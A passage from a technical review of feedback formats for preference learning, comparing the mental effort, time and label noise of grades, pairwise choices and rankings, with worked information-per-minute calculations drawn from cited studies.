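Sometimes a labeller may have no stable preference for either format to measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines 44 cases in which a labeller gave identical content clearly different scores. It classifies 57 per cent of them as "non-attitudes", where the content gave people no basis for a firm opinion, and 32 per cent as preferences that people formed on the spot from competing considerations. All the cases were chosen because the scores were inconsistent, so these figures don't show how common the problem is. But if a labeller has no real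 opinion on two summaries, a disagreement between their scores and their comparison doesn't mean that either is wrong.

To distinguish noise from a change in what people judge, a researcher could have the same people judge the same pairs twice in each format, with a long enough break for them to forget their answers. If noise explains all the disagreement, how often people change their answers within each format should predict how often the two formats disagree. With enough people per pair, the majority should also favour the same item in both formats. If people judge different things in each format, some pairs will still have different winners in the two formats, however many labels the researcher collects.

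That experiment still wouldn't show which format is closer to what people should want. To test that, the researcher could plant errors, as in a pilot, and add versions that state the same facts more confidently. By this test, the better format is the one in which more people mark down the errors and fewer reward the confident wording.

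## How much mental effort does each format take?

Kaufmann and colleagues claim that ranking several items puts a higher cognitive load on the labeller than choosing between two. By the same logic, choosing between two items should take more effort than grading one. Yet in all seven of Shah and colleagues' experiments, people finished sooner when they compared items than when they scored them. These times alone can't show whether the claim is wrong, because a faster task doesn't necessarily take less mental effort.

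### Four measures of effort

Decision time is the easiest measure to record. It runs from when the items appear to when the labeller answers, so it includes reading and waiting as well as thinking. A labeller who watches a ten-second video before answering takes at least ten seconds, however easy the decision is. Decision time can also fall because the labeller has stopped paying attention.

Researchers can instead give people a small second task to do during the main one, such as pressing a key whenever a circle changes colour. The more working memory the main task takes up, the more slowly people should react to the circle. However, the second task also adds to their workload. In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), people remotely assisted automated vehicles while doing secondary tasks of varying difficulty. Their ratings of their own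 workload depended far more on the secondary task than on the driving scenario.

A third method is to ask people how much mental effort a task took. The Paas scale, from 1992, does this with one question and nine possible answers. This is unary feedback, so it has the same weakness as a single grade, in that one person's 6 may be another's 4. It works best when the same people rate every format.

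The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), from 1988, is a questionnaire about mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the original procedure, people also compare these six in pairs to decide how much each should count, but many researchers now take a plain average. *Just Like This* (2026), a study of interfaces for graphics software, uses the plain average and adds a separate question about tired hands, because the question on physical demand is worded for the whole body.

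An overall workload score that averages six answers can hide which kind of load changed. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compares people who answered preference questions about a robot with people in an earlier study who taught a robot by moving its arm. Overall workload was lower for the questions, but much of the difference could come from physical demand, which averaged 3.8 for the questions and 31.7 for moving the arm. The 2026 study found no evidence that the questions took more mental effort, which is a weaker result than the lower overall score suggests.

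### A thumb or a choice of two

*Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) used three of these measures and one question from the NASA-TLX. Its 144 online participants gave feedback in four formats: demonstrating the right behaviour, giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choosing the better of two options, and marking the best part of an example. Half of them worked on a computer game in which a lunar lander must land upright between two flags, and the other half worked on one-word captions for photographs.

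Each participant answered five questions in every format. The researchers used all 24 possible orders of the formats, so practice and tiredness should have affected all four about equally. During each question, participants also had to press a key whenever a circle turned pink. They rated their confidence after every answer and their mental effort, on the Paas scale, after every format. The table shows how choosing between two options compared with giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

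| Measure | Lunar lander | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Mental effort | Choice harder | No significant difference |
| Reaction to the circle | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Time to answer | Choice slower | No significant difference |
| Confidence in each answer | Lower for choice | Lower for choice |
| Needless complexity | No significant difference | Choice more complex |
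| Frustration and ease of use | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Preferred format | Choice | Thumb |

Choosing between two items meant watching a second video in the lunar lander task, but only seeing one extra word with the same photograph in the caption task. This suggests that the second video accounted for much of the extra effort and that comparing is not very demanding in itself. But different people did the two tasks, which also differ in other ways. The caption task showed no significant difference in effort, though the test could have missed a small one.

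In both tasks, participants were less confident when choosing between two items than when judging one, even when choosing meant reading only one extra word. This may be partly because an image-recognition program wrote the captions, and when two captions are both wrong, it is easy to give either a thumbs-down but hard to say which is better. It is hard to choose between two crashed landers for the same reason.

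The measures also contradicted each other. Participants who worked on captions rated marking part of the image as the hardest of the four formats and spent the most time on it, but they reacted to the circle fastest while doing it. Koppol and colleagues suggest that longer questions may have influenced reaction times by giving people more opportunities to respond to the circle. Similar reaction times for thumbs and choices are therefore weak evidence that the two take equal effort.

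The experiment didn't include rankings of three or more items or scales with more than two levels. Koppol and colleagues chose simple versions of each format, assuming that these would show any important differences. They had expected effort to rise with the number of possible answers, but demonstrations, which allow by far the most, were among the easiest formats to use. The researchers suggest that people don't consider every possible answer, just as someone typing a caption doesn't run through every word they know.

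### Clips of one or two seconds

*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also compared grading single clips as good or bad with choosing between two clips. Twenty people judged one- or two-second clips of simulated robots learning to run, swim or do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes on each format, in random order, with a ten-minute break in between.

Participants gave 14.03 grades or made 8.7 choices a minute, about 4.3 seconds per grade and 6.9 per choice. Watching a second clip accounts for one or two of the 2.6 extra seconds, so choosing probably took slightly longer than grading even without the extra viewing. Participants also reported that choosing was more mentally demanding and more discouraging. These reports agree with the lunar-lander result, but asking the same people about both formats side by side may have encouraged them to look for differences.

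For the running robot, choosing between two clips took more than twice as long as grading one. White and colleagues attribute this mainly to pairs of clips that looked very similar. The same would happen with summaries A and B of the swimming pool article, which both easily earn a thumbs-up but are hard to choose between. Summary C would have the opposite effect. It reads well but gets the cost of repairs wrong, so a labeller may hesitate over whether to give it a thumbs-up but quickly prefer A. The effort a format takes therefore depends partly on which items the developer shows.

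Neither format was clearly more popular. Participants in White and colleagues' study liked both equally, and one liked comparing because it was more challenging. Koppol and colleagues' lunar-lander participants preferred choosing to giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, although they rated choosing as harder. A developer therefore can't assume that the format labellers prefer takes less effort.

### From one slider to a ranking with distances

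Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, extended the comparison to longer lists. They wrote the paper in 2022 but didn't release it until October 2026. Their 360 participants gave feedback to a program that adjusted its settings in response, to produce either better summaries of news articles or better colours in photographs. Each participant used one of six interfaces for three articles or three photographs:

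- a slider for one item
- a choice between two items, with ties allowed
- a separate slider for each of several items
- a ranking without ties
- a ranking with ties
- a ranking with distances, in which people placed items on labelled levels from "terrible" to "excellent"

For the first four rounds, the program chose what to show without using participants' answers. After that, it used their answers to choose, and participants could stop when they were satisfied. Every task ended after at most 20 rounds. The table compares two of the formats, choosing between two items and ranking with distances. The figures are approximate averages calculated from the coefficients in the paper's results tables, assuming the researchers recorded time in seconds.

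| | Summaries, choice | Summaries, ranking | Photographs, choice | Photographs, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per round | 40 | 67 | 7 | 22 |
| Seconds per item | 19 | 18 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Rounds per task | 7.0 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Satisfaction out of 100 | 69 | 65 | 58 | 60 |

Each round of ranking took longer in both tasks, as expected, since people judged about four items instead of two. The time per item was about the same for summaries, but people took significantly longer per photograph when they ranked. This second result, from Ou and colleagues' own table, contradicts their conclusion that longer lists don't slow down individual judgements. Photographs are quick to look at, so putting several in order may take up a larger share of the total time.

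Ranking didn't noticeably reduce the number of rounds people went through before stopping. Multiplying the seconds per round by the number of rounds gives roughly five minutes per article for choices and seven and a half for rankings. For photographs, the totals are about one minute for choices and more than three for rankings.

Although people had only one item to look at with the single slider, a round took about as long as a choice between two summaries and longer than a choice between two photographs. People also went through more rounds with the slider in both tasks. The slider may have seemed slow partly because, after the first four rounds, the program always included the best version so far in a choice between two, so people had probably seen one of them already. But participants who chose between summaries typically stopped after about seven rounds, so this would have helped them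 in only about three.

Participants mainly rated their satisfaction with the final result, so the scores are a weak measure of effort. They are also unreliable for one interface, the ranking with ties. For summaries, the results tables imply a score of 59 for this ranking, ten points below the choice between two. But the paper's text reverses the order, giving averages of 73.67 for the ranking and 63.75 for the choice.

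The study didn't use a workload scale, and decision time alone doesn't show how hard people were working at any given moment. People who spend 67 seconds ranking four summaries may be working just as hard as those who spend 40 seconds on a choice, only for longer, or they may be struggling to keep all four in mind.

People also clicked "I don't know" more often when they had to rank summaries without ties than when ties were possible, which is another sign of difficulty. They judged the same number of items in both versions, so the extra difficulty came from the answers the interface allowed.

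### Why a single grade can be light or heavy

The response scale largely explains why these results seem to conflict with those of Shah and colleagues. All three groups of participants judged one item at a time, but White and colleagues' graders only had to decide whether a clip was good or bad. Shah and colleagues' participants had to produce a number, such as the distance between two cities, and Ou and colleagues' participants had to choose a position on a 100-point slider. Grading a clip as good or bad was faster than choosing between two items, producing a number was slower, and using the slider took as long or longer.

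Research on recommendation websites supports this view. In *Rating*, Sparling and Sen collected 12,847 ratings of films and products from 348 users to compare the time and cognitive load of four scales: a "like" button, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, five stars and a 100-point slider. Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) note that earlier research found coarse scales such as thumbs quicker, but in their own analysis, ratings on these scales were less useful for predicting what users would like. To weigh speed against usefulness, they proposed measuring *preference bits per second*, which is how much information about a user's preferences a scale yields each second.

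A slower format can still yield more information per second. Suppose a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating takes four seconds and yields 0.4 bits, while a 1–7 score takes eight seconds and yields one bit. The thumbs rating then yields 0.1 bits per second and the score 0.125. If the labeller can't use the seven levels consistently and the score yields only 0.6 bits, its rate falls to 0.075 bits per second, and the thumbs rating is more efficient.

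A fine scale can be quick to use. In *Baby Bear*, a slider was the quickest of the scoring interfaces for rating the sentiment of reviews. A labeller can drag a slider to roughly the right place without deciding on an exact number. A slider probably takes more effort when small movements matter, as they do when a program uses each answer to decide what to show next.

### Reading costs

The length of the items can affect effort more than the scale does. In the earlier example of 60-word summaries of a 600-word article, a labeller reads for only 15 seconds longer to compare two summaries than to score one. Ranking four adds another 30 seconds, for a total reading time of three and a half minutes. Most of that time goes on the article, so a labeller who judges several summaries together gives more answers for each reading of it. In Koppol and colleagues' caption task, the photograph was the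 shared material, as the article is here.

When the question is short and the answers are long, judging several answers together saves little reading, because only the question is shared. If each answer takes two minutes to read, ranking four takes eight minutes of reading. By the time the labeller finishes the fourth answer, six minutes have passed since the end of the first, and remembering it takes effort that a grader of single answers doesn't have to make. Rereading it eases the strain on memory but takes more time.

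### Many easy questions

Even if each answer takes little effort, a format can be tiring because it needs so many answers. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with paralysis how they would like a kitchen robot to behave. They watched videos of the robot and gave their preferences in three ways. A questionnaire with settings such as slow, medium or fast took them 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, and comments in their own words took 6 minutes 16 seconds. The third way was to compare pairs of configurations. Comparing every pair would have taken 153 choices, but participants had made about 41, at roughly 44 seconds each, when the researchers stopped them after half an hour.

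Participants reported a heavier load for comparisons than for comments on all six NASA-TLX questions. But they also spent almost five times as long on the comparisons, and the questionnaire doesn't separate the difficulty of a single comparison from the fatigue of doing 41 in a row. One participant who gave comments straight after the comparisons rated the comments as unusually tiring too, which Shankar and colleagues attribute to leftover fatigue.

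Few developers would compare every pair, and most labellers don't have the physical limitations of these participants. The questionnaire also let people set the robot's behaviour directly, which isn't possible for the quality of a summary. Still, labellers' workload depends on the number of answers as well as the effort each one takes. One ranking of four summaries may be less work than the six pairwise choices it replaces, even if it is harder than any one of them.

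### Does effort rise with the number of items?

Judging two items seems to take more effort than judging one when both formats offer only two possible answers. The lunar-lander results and White and colleagues' study support this, although the caption results suggest that the increase can be too small to detect when the second item adds little to look at. Grading one item on a fine scale can take as long as choosing between two items, or longer, so the number of items alone doesn't determine which format is easier.

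There is much less evidence about going from two items to three or more. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts found a groupwise interface more efficient than comparing two items at a time, but more mentally demanding. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) reports different results. Twenty-one online workers looked for a magazine cover photo with the right balance of realism and vivid colour, then rated the mental effort of four kinds of feedback from 1 to 5.

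| Feedback | Average mental effort |
|---|---|
| Full ranking | 2.25 |
| Choice between two | 2.75 |
| Partial ranking | 3.00 |
| Sliders for desired and minimum levels | 3.75 |

The full ranking had the lowest effort score, which isn't what we'd expect if effort simply rose with the number of items judged at once. But the paper doesn't report a test of the differences between the choice and the two rankings, and with 21 people a gap of half a point could be due to chance. The sliders scored significantly higher than the other three formats. The researchers suggest that people were unfamiliar with sliders and that setting exact values may take more effort than ranking items or clicking a button.

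A labeller can also rank items without thinking about all of them at once. Sorting four summaries by comparing two at a time takes at most five comparisons, and a drag-and-drop screen keeps track of the order so far. Each decision may then be no harder than an ordinary choice between two, though there are more of them. This should work well for photographs and short summaries, which the labeller can take in again at a glance. With four answers of 480 words each, every comparison may mean going back to a text the labeller read several minutes ago. Kaufmann and colleagues' claim is most likely to hold in such cases, but none of these studies measured mental effort for rankings of texts that long.

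## Does harder judging make worse labels?

A demanding format does not necessarily produce worse labels. The usual worry is that a harder question takes up more of the labeller's working memory, so the labeller takes less care and the label gets worse. But a labeller who finds four summaries hard to rank may take longer instead, and one who takes less care may still give the right answer if the difference is obvious.

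The psychologist Jon Krosnick described the same problem in surveys in 1991 and called it *satisficing*, which means settling for an answer that seems good enough instead of working out the best one. He argued that people do it more when a question is hard and less when they are able and motivated. On this view, a labeller who cares about the task can still answer a hard question well.

A label can get worse in several ways, and collecting more labels doesn't repair all of them.

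| Problem | Example | Do more labellers fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | A labeller picks C over B by mistake | Yes |
| Drift | A labeller becomes more lenient during the day | Only if each sees the items in a different order |
| Shortcut | A labeller picks C because it reads well | No, if most labellers do the same |
| Missing answer | A labeller skips every close pair | No, if most labellers skip the same pairs |

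### Hard items and hard formats

Labellers often contradict themselves about two summaries as close as A and B, no matter how little effort the format takes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons of AI answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time. People were so inconsistent about answers they had first called "slightly better" that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where one answer had been called "much better". Everyone used the same five-point comparison throughout, so the format can't explain why some pairs gave less consistent labels than others.

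*A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) cites similar figures from a 2020 project that trained a model to write summaries. The project's researchers agreed with each other on about 65 per cent of the hardest comparisons and 80 per cent of the easiest. When they discussed a comparison first, they agreed 95 per cent of the time, though some may just have deferred to the others.

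Single grades have the same difficulty, since a borderline summary can get a thumbs-up one day and a thumbs-down the next. A fair comparison of formats therefore has to use the same items, or equally close ones, in each.

Mistakes on close pairs can do more damage than mistakes on clear ones, even though neither choice in a close pair is a bad one. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two small reward models after reversing 30 per cent of the labels. Reversing the labels on the closest pairs nearly destroyed what the models learned, while reversing those on the clearest pairs left it largely intact. In the smaller model, 40 per cent of preferences flipped in the first case and 23 per cent in the second. This is a worst case, because Wu reversed every label in the chosen group. Labellers who guess on close pairs still get about half of them right, so their labels carry no information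 about those pairs but don't consistently mislead the model.

### Picking one summary or ranking several

Gooding and colleagues' experiment with professional annotators comes close to testing the chain. Six trained annotators picked the best of five summaries for each of 500 articles. For another 500, they chose how many of the five summaries to select and ranked those. Three annotators judged each set. Agreement on the best summary, measured by *kappa* (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), averaged 0.59 when annotators picked one summary and 0.46 when they ranked several. Agreement was lower with ranking for 11 of the 15 pairs of annotators, and ranking also took longer.

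Gooding and colleagues attribute the drop partly to higher cognitive load, which they inferred from the task and the times rather than measured. The ranking task also used a new interface, which let annotators highlight words, whereas they had used the old one for six months. Kappa was 0.52 over the last 100 rankings, so unfamiliarity probably caused part of the drop. The annotators saw five summaries in both tasks, so the experiment changed the answer they had to give, not the number of items they judged together.

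The new interface also recorded how often annotators changed their top choice before submitting. The number of changes was related to how much annotators agreed, so a developer could use it to find uncertain labels without asking extra questions.

### Lawyers, rubrics and long answers

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did vary the number of items judged at once. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 carried out each of 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a first interview with a client, at three levels of quality set by its instructions. For each task, a lawyer either scored three outputs one at a time against a detailed rubric or compared them in pairs. The 51 lawyers alternated methods from task to task.

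| | Rubric score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per judgement | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |
| Judgements matching the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |

Guessing would match the intended order half the time. The slower format also produced more errors, as the chain predicts, but it had fewer items on the screen. The rubric may have been slow because the lawyers had to consider many criteria, and inaccurate because the criteria missed what made one output better. Outputs of different quality had tied scores on a single criterion about three-quarters of the time.

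Some of the speed and accuracy of comparisons may have come from lawyers simply picking the longer output, which was usually the better one. To test this, the researchers rewrote the weaker outputs to reverse which output in each pair was longer, and returning lawyers judged 300 such pairs. Yang and colleagues estimate that about 66 per cent of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. If that share holds for all the comparisons, the remaining advantage would make the lawyers right only about 56 per cent of the time, hardly better than the rubric scores. However, length may have helped the rubric scores too, and a longer legal answer may actually be better because it covers more.

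No single experiment appears to have varied the number of items and measured both mental load and label errors. Shah and colleagues, and later Yang and colleagues, varied the number of items and measured errors, but they recorded time instead of load. Koppol and colleagues measured load directly, but they were studying how the formats felt to use, not how many labels were wrong.

### Confident mistakes

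People can also use a confident tone as a shortcut when judging quality. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to write assertively, cautiously, simply or in complex language. The models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers checked the outputs for errors, and another scored their overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

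Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive answers. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones.

Crowdworkers agreed more on whether an answer was a refusal, which is obvious at a glance, than on whether it contained factual errors, which take work to check (0.94 against 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement). This fits the idea that people rely on tone when checking is hard, but Hosking and colleagues didn't test it by making the same check easier or harder and seeing whether the bias changed. The crowdworkers weren't careless. When the researchers slipped in an answer to a different prompt, crowdworkers rated it below the other answer on the screen over 97 per cent of the time.

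They also marked those misplaced answers down for factual errors, although an answer to the wrong question can be true. Their overall impression seems to have affected how they judged each quality, so breaking a hard question into smaller ones may not remove a shortcut.

Hosking and colleagues showed people two answers at a time because they expected five to increase cognitive load and make people less engaged. Their study doesn't test that expectation.

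### Do labellers wear out?

There is little direct evidence on fatigue in preference labelling, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes. The paper gives reasons to expect that strain affects labels, but they come mainly from content moderation and safety labelling.

There is more evidence on single-item labels. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. The students worked through seven batches over about ten weeks. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last.

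The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, which the researchers interpret as a sign of labelling on autopilot. But if the labels in the finished dataset came in random order, the average run would be about 1.6, so the longer runs are weak evidence of autopilot. Speed doesn't explain the decline in agreement either. The students sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was steady, and agreement dropped most after their speed had levelled off.

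Agreement depended mainly on how far apart in time the students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that exams and deadlines made the students spread out their work. Another possibility is that students who labelled the same tweet within a minute of each other were sitting together and discussing it, even though the software hid their labels from each other. The kappa of 0.98 would then be too high, and some of the decline would come from the students judging independently.

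Labels can also change from one day to the next without changing during a session. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled passages from research papers, with "annoying" as one of the possible labels. One annotator used it for 5.6 per cent of passages from 2026 papers in the first batch and 10 per cent in the second, which came on a different day. There was no upward trend within either batch. The researchers also repeated 80 passages without telling the annotators. One annotator gave the same label 61 times and the other 67. Hidden repeats like these let a developer measure random error and drift directly, in any format.

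The closest evidence for comparisons is about pace. Annotators for *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) read 60 pairs of roughly 500-word stories and judged them on six qualities. The slowest annotator took a median of 418 seconds per pair, or about seven hours for all 60 at that rate. All the annotators kept a fairly steady pace, with no sign of rushing. That is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that their judgements stayed as good, because the students' agreement about tweets dropped while their pace was steady.

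### How a learning algorithm represents carelessness

Developers can account for random error with a single number in the choice model, the *rationality parameter* β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, use this formula for comparisons:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta r_A}}{e^{\beta r_A} + e^{\beta r_B}}$$

The labeller picks at random when β is 0 and nearly always picks the higher-scoring item when β is very large. When β is 1, the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

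Summaries B and C have hidden scores 1.1 apart. When β is 1, the labeller has a 75 per cent chance of choosing B and each answer conveys 0.19 bits, as calculated earlier. When β is 0.5, the chance falls to 63 per cent and each answer conveys 0.05 bits, so the developer needs almost four times as many answers to get the same information.

Assuming too high a β makes a developer overconfident. Suppose the developer knows that the two scores differ by 1.1 but not which summary is better, and three labellers all pick C. If the labellers' true β is 0.5, all three will pick the worse summary about one time in 20. A developer who assumes a β of 1 would be 96 per cent sure that C is better, but should be only 84 per cent sure. Ghosal and colleagues found in simulations that overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, and they recommend a low value when in doubt.

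If all the labels come from one format, the developer often doesn't need to know β. The formula contains only the product of β and the scores, so halving β has the same effect as halving every gap between scores, and a reward model can fit the labels by learning smaller gaps. β matters when a developer combines sources with different amounts of noise, such as quick comparisons and long rankings. Using one β for all of them gives the noisier labels too much weight and the cleaner ones too little.

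Ghosal and colleagues estimate β separately for each type of feedback by giving people a known goal and seeing how often they act against it. They tested this with seven people in a grid game, who either compared two routes or demonstrated one themselves using deliberately slippery controls. Estimating β improved what the program learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the program could choose which type of feedback to ask for. The study didn't include single grades or rankings, but a developer could estimate β for these in a pilot on items with known answers.

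A single β can't represent a labeller's use of a shortcut. Someone who always picks the longer summary is perfectly consistent, so β will be high even though the scores will measure length. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, estimating β helped when the simulated people were short-sighted but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen.

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, criticise such models more broadly. They argue that feedback depends on the person and the situation, and changes as people learn, tire or lose motivation. A fixed β implies that a labeller's three-hundredth answer is as reliable as the first. Lindner and El-Assady list research questions instead of proposing a new model, and accept that more realistic models will probably make learning harder. A developer could give each labeller a separate β, or let it change during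 a session, but would need more labels to estimate the extra values.

### Asking easier questions

Developers can also reduce errors by choosing questions that people can answer reliably. Programs that select questions automatically often pick the ones whose answers are hardest to predict. These can be pairs of nearly equal items, for which the answers are mostly noise.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, studied robots that learn what people want by asking them questions. Their method chooses questions by information gain, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty when answering. Suppose a developer doesn't know whether a labeller cares more about the date in a summary or about smooth writing. If shown two almost identical summaries, the labeller would choose at random, so both uncertainties would be one bit and the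 developer would learn nothing. The developer could instead pair a clumsy summary that gives the date with a smooth one that leaves it out. If the labeller chooses the summary with their preferred quality 90 per cent of the time, the developer's uncertainty is still one bit but the labeller's is only 0.47 bits, so the developer gains 0.53 bits of information.

Bıyık and colleagues report that in simulations and a user study, their method produced easy questions and learned people's preferences faster. A question is easy in this sense if the person knows which answer to give. Choosing between two long essays of obviously different quality would be easy, even if they took ten minutes to read.

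Asking about fewer qualities on each screen might also help, but the evidence is indirect. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study did better when making one overall choice between two outputs than when judging a single output with a whole rubric, so the number of outputs may explain some or all of the difference.

### Letting labellers decline

When labellers with no preference have to choose, their guesses look like real preferences in the data. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a workshop in Montréal where residents compared an image generator's output before and after it was trained on local people's preferences about public spaces. Of 2,100 answers, 700 favoured the trained version, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. Without the neutral answers, the trained version won 70 per cent of the time. If residents had tossed a coin instead of answering neutrally,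 it would have won about 60 per cent of the time.

A neutral answer can mean that both images are equally good, that the labeller has mixed feelings, or that the labeller doesn't want to think about it. Krosnick counted saying "don't know" as one way people avoid effort. Separate buttons for "about the same" and "can't tell" would at least distinguish close items from those the labeller can't judge. Mushkani's results don't show whether a neutral option makes the remaining choices more reliable.

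Some developers might prefer to remove unreliable labellers after collecting the labels. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removing the most inconsistent labellers changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. It also moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Their inconsistency wasn't just random error, which would have largely cancelled out. But the change doesn't show that the remaining labels were better, because some of the people removed may have had mixed feelings about hard cases.

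Asking labellers to explain their choices may not catch careless choices. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people compared AI answers and then gave reasons. Four times per person, the page for reasons presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. People missed 91 per cent of these swaps, and their explanations were as long as those for choices they had actually made and took a similar time. The page showed only one answer, so people had to remember the other, and missing a swap doesn't prove that the original choice was careless. Still, a sensible explanation is poor evidence that the label records what the person preferred.

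### What a quick answer means

Response times may help because they cost nothing to collect and may show how strong a preference is. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a standard model from psychology, the *drift-diffusion model*, in which people gather noisy evidence until they have enough to choose. The evidence builds up at a rate equal to the gap between the two scores, Δ. In the paper's version, the chance of each choice follows the Bradley-Terry formula, and the average decision time works out as

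$$E[t] = \frac{\tanh(\Delta/2)}{2\Delta}$$

where tanh is a function that levels off at 1 as the gap grows. With the hidden scores in the example, a choice between A and D takes about 39 per cent less time than one between A and B.

Decision times are most useful when the gap between two items is large, because choices alone barely distinguish one large gap from another. Widening the gap from 3 to 5 raises the chance that the better item is chosen only from 95 to 99 per cent, but it cuts the decision time by about a third.

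Two papers apply this to training. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times as a sign of preference strength. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) combines response times and choices in one training formula, designed so that small errors in the model of response times don't bias the scores. It also cites earlier work on a simpler learning problem, in which adding response times substantially reduced the data needed.

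The formula covers only the time people spend deciding, while recorded times also include reading and can be short because a labeller wasn't paying attention. Separating reading from deciding would help. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how labellers moved between the prompt and the two responses before choosing, and estimated which words they looked at. With this kind of record, a developer could discard a quick choice if the labeller had never looked at one of the responses.

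## When is it worth ranking several items at once?

A labeller who has read an article and two summaries of it needs little extra time to read two more. For this reason, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to pick the best of four texts, which spreads the effort of reading and understanding the prompt over more options.

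The longer the prompt, the more this saves. Ziegler and colleagues give the example of a 1,000-word article with 100-word summaries. A labeller would read 1,200 words to judge two summaries and 1,400 to judge four, or 17 per cent more. In their experiments on writing style, prompts were 32 to 64 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and continuations were 24 tokens. With a 48-token prompt, going from two continuations to four increases the reading by half. In the earlier Plackett-Luce example, picking the best of four conveyed about a third more information than choosing between two. By that measure, the extra options are worth reading for the long article but not for the short prompts.

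A full ranking gives more information from the same reading than picking only the best item, because it also records the order of the other items. But the labeller has to spend time working out that order.

### Counting the seconds

A simple model with assumed times can weigh the extra information against the extra time. Suppose a labeller takes 40 seconds to read an answer and 10 seconds to compare two answers. Choosing between two answers then takes 90 seconds. Ranking four answers requires at most five comparisons, so it takes up to 210 seconds. The table adds two other cases and shows the most information that a labeller who makes no mistakes could provide.

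| Assumed task | Time, pair | Time, ranking of four | Bits per minute, pair | Bits per minute, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers: 40 s each, 10 s per comparison | 90 s | 210 s | 0.67 | 1.31 |
| Images: 2 s each, 3 s per comparison | 7 s | 23 s | 8.6 | 12.0 |
| Summaries: 150 s for the article, 15 s each, 10 s per comparison | 190 s | 260 s | 0.32 | 1.06 |

For long answers, ranking almost doubles the maximum information an annotator can give in a set time. It more than triples that maximum for summaries of one article, but adds only 40 per cent for images. The whole advantage comes from reading the material once and using it in several comparisons. If reading took no time, separate choices would be slightly more efficient, because each comparison yields at most one bit and sorting four items can take five comparisons to produce 4.58 bits.

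Longer lists raise the maximum rate of information further. With the best sorting method, ranking nine answers needs at most 19 comparisons, which would take 550 seconds and yield 2.0 bits per minute. But this assumes the labeller still remembers the first answer nine minutes later.

Real labellers make mistakes, so their judgements convey less information. With the noise in the earlier example, a comparison conveyed 0.37 bits on average and a ranking 1.46. This reduces the ranking's advantage in information per minute to 70 per cent for long answers and 20 per cent for images. For the summaries, the ranking still yields almost three times as much information per minute as a comparison.

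These figures assume that people are just as careful when they rank. If ranking makes their judgements noisier, we can represent this with a lower β. The advantage of ranking disappears if the chance of placing B above C falls from 75 per cent to 68 per cent for long answers, 72 per cent for images or 63 per cent for the summaries. Even a small loss of care therefore removes the benefit of ranking images, while ranking summaries of a long article is still worthwhile after a larger one.

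The noise in the example is realistic, or even a little low. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who repeated a comparison gave the same answer 68 per cent of the time. If all the pairs were equally hard, that would mean people chose their usual favourite 80 per cent of the time, and a single answer would convey about 0.28 bits.

The reading times may be too short for difficult material. Annotators for *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took 419 seconds (about 7 minutes) to choose between two long responses to a deliberately challenging query. At that rate, ranking four responses could take around 14 minutes.

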